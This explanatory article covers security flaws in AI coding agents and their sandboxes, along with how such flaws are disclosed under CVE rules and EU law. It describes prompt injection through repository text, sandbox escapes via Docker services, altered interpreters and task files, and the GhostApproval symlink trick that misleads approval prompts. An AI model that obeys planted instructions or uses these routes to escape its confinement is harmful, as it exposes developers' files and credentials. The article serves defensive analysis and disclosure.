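# Disclosing security flaws in AI coding agents and their sandboxes

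## How coding agents are confined and how software flaws are announced

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read a codebase, edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Developers run them on their own laptops and on build servers, which compile and test a team's code unattended. Both kinds of machine hold source code, passwords and keys to other systems, so the agent's maker usually offers a sandbox, a technical restriction on which files, network hosts and system functions the agent's commands can reach.

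Agents and sandboxes contain flaws, like any other software. A vendor normally discloses them to users in an advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability, who is at risk, and what they should do. Few users can examine a flaw themselves, so most depend on the advisory, and on the systems that deliver it, to learn whether their installation was vulnerable and whether an update has fixed it.

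### One command, from request to execution

An agent's language model reads and writes text but cannot act on the computer directly. A surrounding program, the harness, does that for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in OpenAI's product. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox, the current folder and the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times before the model returns a final answer.

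OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on Codex's tool calls. The sandbox mode sets what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask for approval. Both refer to the workspace, the project folder that the agent may read and change.

Suppose a developer asks for a bug fix and the model outputs a command to run the project's test suite. The harness checks the command against its rules, then blocks it, allows it or prompts the developer for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code makes this decision before the command runs, based on the command's text and sometimes also on a second model's judgment. If the command is allowed, the harness runs it inside the sandbox, where the operating system enforces the limits regardless of what the command does. The test suite can write to the workspace and a temporary folder.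 It can reach the network only through a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each host name against a list. By default, though, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read most files on the computer, including those that hold credentials.

If the sandbox blocks something the tests need, the model may request a second run without the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a person, a classifier or an existing rule approves that retry.

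Much of the agent never enters the sandbox at all. In Codex, Bolin writes, the sandbox covers only the product's own shell tool, and tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own limits. Claude Code draws the line in a similar place:

| Part of Claude Code | Inside the sandbox? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the processes they start | Yes, if the user has turned the sandbox on | The operating system |
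| Built-in tools for files and web pages | No | Permission rules |
| Hooks (commands the harness runs automatically) and local MCP servers (add-on programs that supply tools) | No | Only the user's own access rights |
| Commands the user has exempted, and approved retries | No | Permission rules and approval |

Codex runs commands in a sandbox without network access by default, whereas Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone enables it. Claude Code has no sandbox on Windows outside the Linux subsystem. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has configured it not to. Two people using the same version can therefore face quite different risks from the same flaw.

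Approval is a weak control when people have to give it all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of clicking through prompts unread approval fatigue, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. When a research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of the testers refused it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with that classifier, and the testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. The direction of the result is still hard to dismiss, because refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable option, in which a reviewer agent takes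 the human's place at the sandbox boundary. "Approval" in an advisory may now mean a decision by either a model or a person.

### Prompt injection

An outsider can steer an agent because the model receives everything as text. When the harness opens a README file, a bug report or a web page, it adds the contents to the same prompt that holds the user's request. Bolin describes roles that give some parts of the prompt more weight than others, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore an outsider's instructions. Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or comment that the model treats as an instruction even though the user didn't write it.

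The attacker needs no account on the developer's machine, only a way to leave text where the agent will read it, such as a public repository that the developer copies. Any command that results starts with whatever access the agent has. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry for a flaw in how Claude Code parsed shell commands, notes that reliable exploitation requires the ability to put untrusted content into the model's context. This requirement is easy to meet because coding agents routinely read other people's text.

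How often injection succeeds depends on the model and its guards. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review and 19.03% against the same model with full access. The test used a browser connection that belonged to neither vendor, and OpenAI has since changed Auto-review. A fixed set of attacks is also a poor measure of how an agent would fare against a patient attacker who adapts to the target.

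An attacker who steers the model gains nothing if the surrounding system refuses the resulting action. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, therefore separates what someone persuades a model to decide from what happens when the decision reaches the operating system. Rashidi reports that the organisers of the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 made the same distinction by excluding model manipulation that crossed no security boundary, and that contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Some flaws don't need an injection at all. For example, Claude Code before version 1.0.111 could execute a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project.

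### Three failures that the press calls an escape

In the strict sense, a sandbox escape is any way that code or an agent inside a sandbox can cause an effect the sandbox was meant to prevent. News coverage uses the term more loosely, for failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

Sometimes the sandbox itself has a flaw, which its maintainer is responsible for fixing. Rashidi gives the example of a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that many container sandboxes rely on. A leaked reference to a folder on the host let a crafted container reach the host's files. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found another case in Google's Antigravity. Its macOS sandbox permitted every operation except those on a list, and the list left out some dangerous ones.

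More often, in their findings, the sandbox worked as configured, and a trusted program outside it acted on a file the agent had written. In Cursor, the sandbox allowed the agent to alter a Python interpreter inside the workspace, and an unsandboxed editor extension later ran that interpreter. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors this hand-off, so their employer benefits from their claim that it is the central problem. Their individual findings have better support, since vendors fixed most of them and published advisories for several. Claude Code and Codex also explicitly defend against this class of flaw by making certain configuration files read-only, even inside the workspace. Such protection depends on a complete list of dangerous files, and in another Cursor flaw the path rules missed Git's configuration because it was in a folder with an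 unexpected name.

The third failure happens at the approval prompt, when the user agrees to one thing and the agent does another. *GhostApproval*, from Wiz, which sells security products, describes a prompt that shows a harmless edit to a project file while a symbolic link (a file entry that points to another location) sends the write to a sensitive file elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* lists the affected products as Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Antigravity and Windsurf. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026) presents this as agents editing files outside their sandbox. That is misleading at least for Claude Code, whose file tools work outside the sandbox by design, so tightening the sandbox would not have helped. A prompt can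 also mislead by omission. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) covers a start-up question in Claude Code that did not make clear that "yes" allowed the agent to execute files in the folder without asking again. The fix was a rewritten warning.

Real flaws do not always fit these distinctions. Some bypass the approval prompt. The parsing errors in CVE-2025-66032, for example, let commands pass as read-only, so users had no chance to refuse them. Others combine several errors. In one flaw listed by GitLab, Claude Code's handling of Git working folders, symbolic links and a Git helper program together allowed code to run outside the macOS sandbox. When an advisory mentions only "a sandbox escape", a security team cannot tell whether to update the agent, the editor or the container software, or to change a setting.

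### From private report to scanner alert

Most flaws become public through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publication follows at an agreed or announced time. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) list the usual elements, including expected response times, an embargo while the vendor prepares a fix, and a coordinated publication date. The program does not require any particular disclosure policy. A researcher who reports privately gives up the chance to warn users immediately and depends on the vendor to respond, fix the flaw and give credit.

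The vendor's staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the problem and deciding whether it counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a condition that permits a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The reference to implicit policy is important for coding agents because users and vendors may disagree about what protection an approval prompt or a sandbox was supposed to provide. If the vendor accepts the report, its engineers write and release a fix.

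The flaw also needs a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and security teams use to track a single vulnerability. CVEs are assigned by organisations called CNAs. CERT/CC, which coordinates disclosures between researchers and vendors, notes in *What is CVE?* that large software vendors are generally CNAs for their own products. The CNA with the closest connection to the product gets the first chance to assign a CVE. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising body must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign a CVE. If the flaw is still private, a researcher who disagrees with a refusal must use dispute resolution instead. The rules for CNAs recommend assigning a CVE whether or not a fix exists, and they forbid basing the decision solely on the type of technology, including artificial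 intelligence.

A CVE identifier can exist for some time before its record is published. The CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags* distinguishes reserved, published and rejected records, and MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* has a separate channel for reporting identifiers that people use in public while the record is still reserved. A flaw can also be patched before it has an identifier. On July 20, 2026, Cohen and colleagues listed one flaw in Codex and one in Cursor that the vendors had patched but for which a CVE was still pending.

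The advisory may appear on the vendor's website or through GitHub, where it receives a GHSA identifier and sometimes a CVE. It usually carries a CVSS score, a standard measure of severity from 0 to 10. Rashidi gives 8.8 for the Claude Code flaw that ran project code before the trust decision, and 7.5 for a later one that let a malicious repository extract data, including the user's Anthropic access keys. A score helps a security team decide what to patch first, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular machine has the vulnerable version and settings.

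Public databases then copy the advisory into a form that programs can read. OSV's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the record of a flaw in Claude Code's list of "safe" commands, includes a weakness category, a severity label and the date GitHub reviewed it. A scanner compares such records with the software it finds and raises an alert when the installed version is in the affected range, which runs from the first version with the flaw to the last. It raises no alert if the record is missing or the range wrongly leaves out the installed version. GitLab files its Claude Code entries under the npm package, and a scanner that reads only package lists may miss a copy that a developer installed as a stand-alone program.

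By this point, most people who rely on the information have had no contact with the researcher or the vendor's engineers. Developers mainly need the fix and a plain instruction. Security teams need the identifier and the range of affected versions because they look after hundreds of machines they cannot check by hand. Buyers use the accumulated record to compare vendors, but it can be incomplete. For GhostApproval, Wiz's table of six products shows CVE identifiers for only two, Amazon's and Cursor's.

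### Automatic updates and pinned versions

The GitLab entries for Claude Code repeat the advice that users on automatic updates already have the fix and everyone else should move to the latest version. This is nearly enough for a developer's laptop. However, a developer may still need to replace passwords and keys after updating if they opened an untrusted repository during the exposure window, the time when their installed version and settings were vulnerable. To work out that window, the developer needs to know the date of the fix and which settings made users vulnerable.

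A build server often runs a pinned version, which automatic updates do not replace. Its operators need to know exactly which releases contain a flaw and which release first fixed it, because upgrading to the latest version also brings in every other change. Those changes can be substantial. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's own settings could override a user's refusal to let commands run again outside the sandbox. Before 2.1.284, the network relay connected to whatever address an approved host name resolved to, even one on the local machine. A team pinned to an older release would overestimate its protection if it read the current documentation without these version notes. If the team cannot upgrade at once, it needs a setting that prevents the flaw from being exploited in the meantime.

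OpenAI's documentation includes a configuration for automated builds in which Codex never asks for permission, since nobody is present to answer. A flaw that depends on misleading a person may be harmless in that setup, but a break in the sandbox removes the main remaining limit on the agent.

Hosted agents run on the vendor's servers, so customers have no fix to install. Codex cloud, for example, runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and its users neither see nor choose the version. The CVE Program has a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services, so these flaws can still have a public record. The useful facts for customers are when the service was vulnerable and whether anyone accessed their data.

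## What standards and laws require vendors to publish

As of October 2026, a vendor that fixes a flaw in a coding agent is largely free to decide how much to publish about it. The international standard on disclosure is voluntary, and the CVE Program recommends more than it requires. EU law is stricter. It already requires vendors to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and to warn affected users. A general duty to publish information about fixed vulnerabilities begins on 11 December 2027.

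### The disclosure standard

ISO/IEC 29147 is the international standard on how vendors should receive vulnerability reports and publish the results. It applies to "vendors who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure" (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2018). A vendor that chooses not to disclose therefore does not breach it, but a customer can make the standard binding by writing it into a contract.

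iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 29147:2020* (2020), a catalogue entry for the European edition, lists some elements of an advisory: identifiers, the date, a title, an overview and the affected products. The full text costs 179 Swiss francs, so a user who wants to hold a vendor to it must first buy a copy.

The current edition of ISO/IEC 29147 dates from October 2018, before coding agents existed in their present form. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. The replacement was at an early stage in October 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC AWI 29147*, and its scope begins with the same words as the 2018 edition's.

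### The CVE Program's rules

The current version of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules use "must" for obligations, "should" for recommendations and "may" for free choices. Most of the rules on whether to publish a flaw use "should".

A CNA should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in a product within its scope and the flaw is public or likely to become public. It should also disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess their risk. Flaws in agents on developers' machines usually require users to act, because those with pinned versions have to install the fix themselves. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should assign an identifier.

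A binding rule prohibits a CNA from assigning an identifier to a flaw it does not intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or someone else is likely to publish it. A vendor that releases a silent fix, meaning a security fix that no advisory or release note identifies as one, therefore goes against a recommendation but does not break an obligation to assign an identifier.

Version 4.2.0 also expands the guidance on default settings, which is relevant to agents whose sandbox is off by default. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. They may decide otherwise if the default is widely known and consistently well documented.

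Once a CNA publicly discloses an identifier it has assigned, it should publish the CVE record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw in prose and link to a public source other than the record itself. It must also give the type or cause of the flaw, although the CNA may add this later if it cannot yet determine it. The CVE Program recommends, but does not require, that the CNA list the fixed versions and update the record when a fix becomes available. It does not require reproduction steps or a list of the settings that expose a user. The operator of a build server may therefore be unable to determine from a compliant record whether a pinned version is safe.

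A vendor that acts as a CNA must also maintain a public place where readers can find vulnerability information without registering. Publishing an advisory there for each CVE is again recommended but not required.

The same rules cover hosted agents. The CNA must use the tag for hosted-only flaws if every known affected product exists only as a hosted service, and must not use it if the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves. Since customers of a hosted agent install no updates, the rules recommend disclosure only if the flaw could cause significant harm or customers need to assess their risk. The vendor makes that judgment, often using server logs that nobody else can see.

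A vendor may refuse to assign an identifier, as Anthropic did for a flaw in Claude Code. If the flaw is public, the supervising body that reviews the refusal has 72 hours from learning of it to direct another CNA to assign an identifier, if it finds a vulnerability. That CNA may be MITRE, which serves as a CNA of last resort. MITRE looks for reasonable evidence and does not publish records for undisclosed flaws, so a researcher who wants a record must be prepared for the details to become public.

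Version 4.2.0 makes it easier to get an identifier for a private flaw when the vendor accepts that the vulnerability exists but chooses not to assign one. The researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to assign the identifier and publish the record, without a formal dispute. The new version also requires CNAs to accept requests without imposing terms that restrict assigning identifiers or publishing records. A CNA that fails to do this loses its right to decide first. This could help researchers when a vendor accepts reports only through a bug bounty programme with confidentiality terms.

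The program is voluntary. Its board may revoke a vendor's CNA status for serious or repeated violations, but losing that status does not stop the vendor from selling its product.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates the security of software and hardware supplied commercially in the EU. A manufacturer that fails to meet the duties described here can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

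From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that has released a security update must publish information about the vulnerability it fixed. This information must include:

- a description of the vulnerability, its impact and its severity
- information that lets users identify the affected product
- clear help with remediation.

The manufacturer may delay publication until users have had a chance to apply the patch, but only in duly justified cases where it considers the risks of publishing greater than the benefits. For products under the act, this limit should rule out fixing a flaw without ever disclosing it.

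The act does not expressly require manufacturers to publish the range of affected versions, a CVE identifier or reproduction steps. The duty to publish starts only when an update is available, so it does not cover a flaw the manufacturer has left unfixed. A separate provision requires manufacturers to remediate vulnerabilities without delay in relation to the risk.

Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from new features. This may help users with pinned versions, who could install a fix without accepting every other change. However, a manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions may limit its fixes to the newest one, provided that users can move to it free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their systems. Makers of coding agents will probably rely on this exception, though a team that has to rebuild its build server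 to upgrade could argue that it faces extra costs.

A product that reached the market before December 2027 is subject to these duties only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. A substantial modification is one that affects the product's compliance with the act's security requirements or changes its intended purpose. Coding agents change so often that few are likely to remain exempt for long.

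### Reports on exploited flaws

The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents came into force earlier. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that it began on 11 September 2026, as scheduled, and covers products already on the market. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but that manufacturers do not have to search old products for past cases.

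According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that a vulnerability is being exploited, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

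These reports go to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They are not public. The national team normally forwards them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but may delay this on security grounds. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) specifies the conditions for such delays. Once a fix exists, ENISA adds publicly known flaws to a European vulnerability database if the manufacturer agrees.

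A separate duty, also in force since September 2026, requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the vulnerability and any steps they need to take. The act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer does not inform users in time, the national team may do so itself.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited, and so must be reported, only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own machine does not meet this definition. For example, vendors would have to report the flaws that Cohen and colleagues found in Cursor and Antigravity only if evidence of a real attack emerged. Until December 2027, the act therefore does not require vendors to publish anything about most flaws that researchers discover and report privately.

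### Downloaded and hosted agents

The act treats installed software and hosted services differently. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, says software is in scope if users receive it and can operate it on their side. Software that runs remotely is regularly out of scope. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says, for example, that a web application used only through a browser is out of scope unless it supports the functionality of a covered product. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects market authorities to consult it when they interpret the act.

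The act does not name coding agents, so whether it covers them has to be inferred from these definitions. An agent that a developer installs on a laptop is very likely a covered product. The product also includes any remote processing it needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. An installed agent cannot work without a language model, so a vendor's own model service probably counts as part of the product. Another company's model service may be excluded, because the act does not cover cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

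A hosted agent that customers use only through a browser is probably outside the act, though the EU's NIS2 directive, a separate cybersecurity law, covers cloud providers above a certain size. A hosted agent that developers can also start from an installed program is harder to classify, because it may count as one of that program's remote functions. A vendor could therefore have to explain a fixed flaw to users of its downloadable agent but not, under the act, to users of its hosted agent.

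The act excludes open-source software that its maker does not monetise, but a free agent can still count as commercial if its maker uses it to sell other services. An open-source agent that depends on a paid model subscription is therefore likely to be covered. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), open-source stewards, which are organisations that support such projects without being their manufacturer, must also report to the extent that they take part in development. The act exempts stewards from its fines.

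### Changes to EU law since 2024

Later EU legislation has not changed the reporting date or, as of September 2026, the December 2027 date for the remaining duties. The EU's AI omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, mainly concerns the AI Act. The title of the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the AI Act and a civil aviation regulation as the laws amended, but not the Cyber Resilience Act. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists a provision, in effect since 2 August, that aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act.

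A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, could change where companies send their reports. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a single entry point for incident reports that companies now file under several laws. In June 2026, the Council of the European Union (2026) was still discussing a version with a national entry point. According to the legislative tracker BILL, the EU institutions were negotiating the proposal on 7 October 2026.

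### AI incident reports

Some AI laws also require incident reports, but the reports go to authorities and cover a different kind of event. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety and security chapter commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days.

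California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts the reports from public records requests and provides for anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

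Both regimes focus on severe harm or loss of control over a model. A parsing error that lets a malicious repository run commands on a developer's laptop would rarely qualify. Even when an incident qualifies, users cannot learn from the report alone which version was vulnerable or what to install.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it makes public | What it leaves to the vendor |
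|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 29147 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Advisories from vendors that choose to follow it | Whether to disclose at all |
| CVE Program rules, version 4.2.0 | CNAs | For each published CVE, an affected product, a description, the type of flaw and a public reference | Whether to disclose a flaw that nobody else has published, and whether to list fixed versions |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of covered products and, in part, open-source stewards | No public report, but manufacturers must inform affected users | The exact timing and detail of the notice to users |
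| Cyber Resilience Act, publication duty from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers of covered products | The description, affected product, impact, severity and remedy for fixed vulnerabilities | Whether to add a CVE, an exact affected range or reproduction steps |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that sign it | No individual incident reports | Whether to tell users of a coding agent about an incident |
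| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Anonymised annual summaries of incidents | Whether to tell users of a coding agent about an incident |

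## Deciding whether a report is a vulnerability

A vendor publishes an advisory only after accepting that a report describes a vulnerability. Coding agents make that judgment difficult because they are designed to run commands and change files. When an agent overwrites a file, the vendor has to work out whether the user permitted the change or the agent crossed a boundary the vendor had promised to enforce.

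Four questions, asked in this order, settle many of these cases and show where the others turn:

1. What did the vendor promise in its documentation?
2. What must an attacker already control for the attack to work?
3. What did the user approve?
4. What happened beyond that approval?

### Applying the test

The documentation comes first because it defines the boundary in dispute. Some vendors describe that boundary in strong terms. In a May 2026 overview of its sandboxes, Anthropic gave its goal as "to set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach", whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who quotes this passage, praised the overview because makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly. Where the documentation lacks detail, the vendor and the researcher have to argue about what a reasonable user would have expected. The CVE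 Program's definition of a vulnerability allows that argument because it includes implicit policies.

An attack matters less if the attacker already needs most of the access it would give them. Someone who can already run programs as the user gains little from tricking the user's agent into running another. With prompt injection, however, the attacker may control only some text in a repository. Whoever triages the report then has to assume that the model will obey that text, even if it refuses when they test it.

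OpenAI's Codex ran commands without approval and outside the sandbox if they were on a list of commands presumed harmless, but it checked only a command's name and ignored options that could make the command write files. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) recounts that Pillar Security reported this flaw on 7 January 2026 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles bug reports for vendors. Bugcrowd's staff could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the planted instruction. Pillar sent a video of a successful attempt and argued that a refusal is a matter of chance, and that nothing in Codex would stop the command once the model complied. OpenAI agreed, scored the flaw 8.6 out of 10 and released a patch on 4 February.

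The arithmetic supports Pillar's position. Suppose a model complies with an attack once in every ten attempts, a rate Fogel uses only as an illustration. Someone who tests the attack three times will see only refusals about 73% of the time, and could easily close a valid report. An attacker who plants the same text where hundreds of agents will read it needs only one of them to comply.

Establishing what the user approved is harder than it sounds, because clicking "yes" approves only what the user could have understood from the screen. Check Point Research tested a Claude Code project containing automatic hook commands. The start-up question mentioned executing files "with your permission" but did not warn that hooks would run without a further prompt. One ran as soon as the researchers agreed to proceed.

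The last step is to compare what the agent did with what the user approved. If a user approves deleting a folder and the agent deletes it, the result may be a disaster, but no boundary has failed. If the user approves an edit in the workspace and the agent changes the file that controls who can log in to the computer, the approval does not cover that change.

### GhostApproval

Wiz reported that second situation to six vendors between February and March 2026 and made it public on 8 July. In each product, the agent followed a symbolic link out of the project when it wrote to a file. The products differed in what they showed the user before writing.

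| Product | What the user saw before the write | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Nothing, though an undo button appeared afterwards | Fixed, with a CVE |
| Windsurf | Nothing, though accept and reject buttons appeared afterwards | Acknowledged the report, no further update |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report, promised an update |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the project file's name | Fixed, with a CVE |
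| Antigravity | A prompt with the project file's name | Fixed, CVE under consideration |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the project file's name | Rejected |

The agents from Amazon, Windsurf and Augment wrote to the file before the user could approve the edit, so those companies could not have argued that the user had agreed. The disagreement concerns the three products that asked for approval. Google and Cursor accepted that their prompts had misled the user, and changed the products. Anthropic replied within a day that the report fell outside its threat model, meaning the attacks it undertakes to defend against. The user had confirmed at the start of the session that they trusted the folder, and had then approved the edit.

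Wiz answered that consent needs accurate information, though it conceded that Anthropic's position was coherent. Its evidence is strong. In the Claude Code test, the model's reasoning identified the file as a symbolic link to a settings file, but the prompt mentioned only an edit to the project file, omitting information the user needed. Anthropic disputed who was responsible but did not deny that the prompt looked like this.

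By the four questions, the report describes a vulnerability in the approval prompt. A permission prompt at least implies that the file it names is the one the agent will change. The attacker needed only a repository that the user would open. The user approved an edit to one file, and the agent wrote to another. A misleading prompt can be a vulnerability even when there is no sandbox escape, as was the case in Claude Code.

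It is less clear which versions of Claude Code behaved this way. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 for its finding and says that versions from 2.1.173 resolve the link and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped after an internal review in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report arrived. If so, version 2.1.42 should have shown the warning, which was missing from the prompt Wiz recorded. The early warning may have missed this case, or Wiz may have tested an older copy, but neither company has explained the difference. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic added the warning around the time Wiz revealed its findings, and leaves out the February date. A team that has pinned a version between 2.1.32 and 2.1.173 cannot tell from these accounts whether its prompts are reliable.

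Wiz also has an interest in the comparison. SecurityWeek notes that Google owns Wiz, and Google makes Antigravity, which competes with the other five products. Wiz rated the Antigravity flaw critical, so there is no sign that it spared Google. Wiz's remark that most vendors treated the problem as a vulnerability is still a weak argument, because it rests on three of the six companies, one of them Google. ITPro reports no evidence that anyone has used the technique in a real attack.

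### Pillar's seven findings

Twelve days later, Cohen and colleagues published seven findings on four products. One of the flaws affected three vendors' products in almost the same form, which allows a closer comparison.

| Product | Boundary that failed and type of error | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox permitted any operation that its block list omitted | Google accepted it as valid but downgraded it as difficult to exploit |
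| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | The sandbox let the agent use a privileged Docker service outside it | Cursor fixed it, OpenAI marked it informational, Google's team called it documented |
| Cursor | An unsandboxed editor extension ran an interpreter that the agent had altered | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | Path rules missed Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE pending |
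| Codex | The list of harmless commands ignored their options | Fixed in 0.95.0 with a bounty, CVE pending |
| Cursor | The editor ran hook commands from the workspace without approval | Fixed in 3.0.0, with a CVE |
| Antigravity | The editor automatically ran a task file that the agent had written | Google accepted it as valid but downgraded it as difficult to exploit |

Lisichkin (2026) reports the responses to the Docker finding in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*. Docker Desktop runs containers on a developer's computer through a background service with wide access to the machine. All three sandboxes blocked writes outside the workspace. But when network access was on, they let the agent contact that service, which could reach the user's entire home folder on the agent's behalf.

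Cursor agreed that this broke its sandbox, rated it high severity and shipped a fix. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but declined a CVE because the attack depended on the user's configuration. It said that Codex's current permissions model denies access to such services unless the user explicitly allows it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

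Cursor and OpenAI disagreed over how much a user accepts by turning on network access. Both attacks required that non-default setting, so it cannot by itself explain the disagreement. A developer who enables the network wants the agent to download packages and read web pages. Few would take the setting as permission to change files throughout their home folder, unless the documentation said so next to the setting. Cursor's verdict fits that expectation best. OpenAI's would be reasonable if the version Lisichkin tested already had the restriction OpenAI described. He reports that the attack worked with only the network enabled, but gives no version number for Codex. Google's answer depends on the exact wording of Gemini CLI's documentation, which Lisichkin does not quote.

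Pillar's summary of the series marks the Docker finding as fixed without distinguishing between the three products, and Techzine reported the issue as resolved. Readers of either would conclude that OpenAI and Google had also issued fixes, but both companies had declined to treat the report as a vulnerability.

The difficulty of an attack affects its severity, but a boundary that fails only under unusual conditions has still failed. Google followed this distinction when it accepted both reports as valid vulnerabilities and then lowered their ratings. It said an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing an injection, which is a more convincing reason to downgrade one report than the other.

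According to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026), the flaw in Antigravity's macOS sandbox can be exploited only if the user has switched off Secure Mode, which is on by default, kept the terminal sandbox on, and allowed every command to run without asking. These conditions considerably narrow the group at risk, but Lisichkin argues that people choose this combination because they believe the sandbox protects them. This is plausible, though he gives no figures on how many do.

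The task-file flaw needed much less. Lisichkin (2026) reports in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7* that it bypassed Secure Mode and that the user only had to restart the editor and reopen the project. Developers do this routinely, and the injected text can make the agent ask them to. The only other requirement is that someone opens a repository containing hostile text, which is an ordinary situation that a coding agent's sandbox has to handle.

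The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* states, citing the website Neowin, that Google patched neither flaw. Pillar reproduces a response from Google that does not mention a patch, and lists no advisory for either flaw. Antigravity users therefore know that Google considers the flaws real, but they have no official statement on whether the flaws remain.

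Even full acceptance does not guarantee a public record. *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's vulnerability database, still showed no CVE for the flaw in Codex's command list on 21 July, more than five months after OpenAI patched it.

### Two reports on Claude Cowork

Anthropic has also rejected two reports about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The difference between them shows how much depends on where an attack begins. Cowork is not strictly a coding agent, but it confines commands in a similar way, by running them inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

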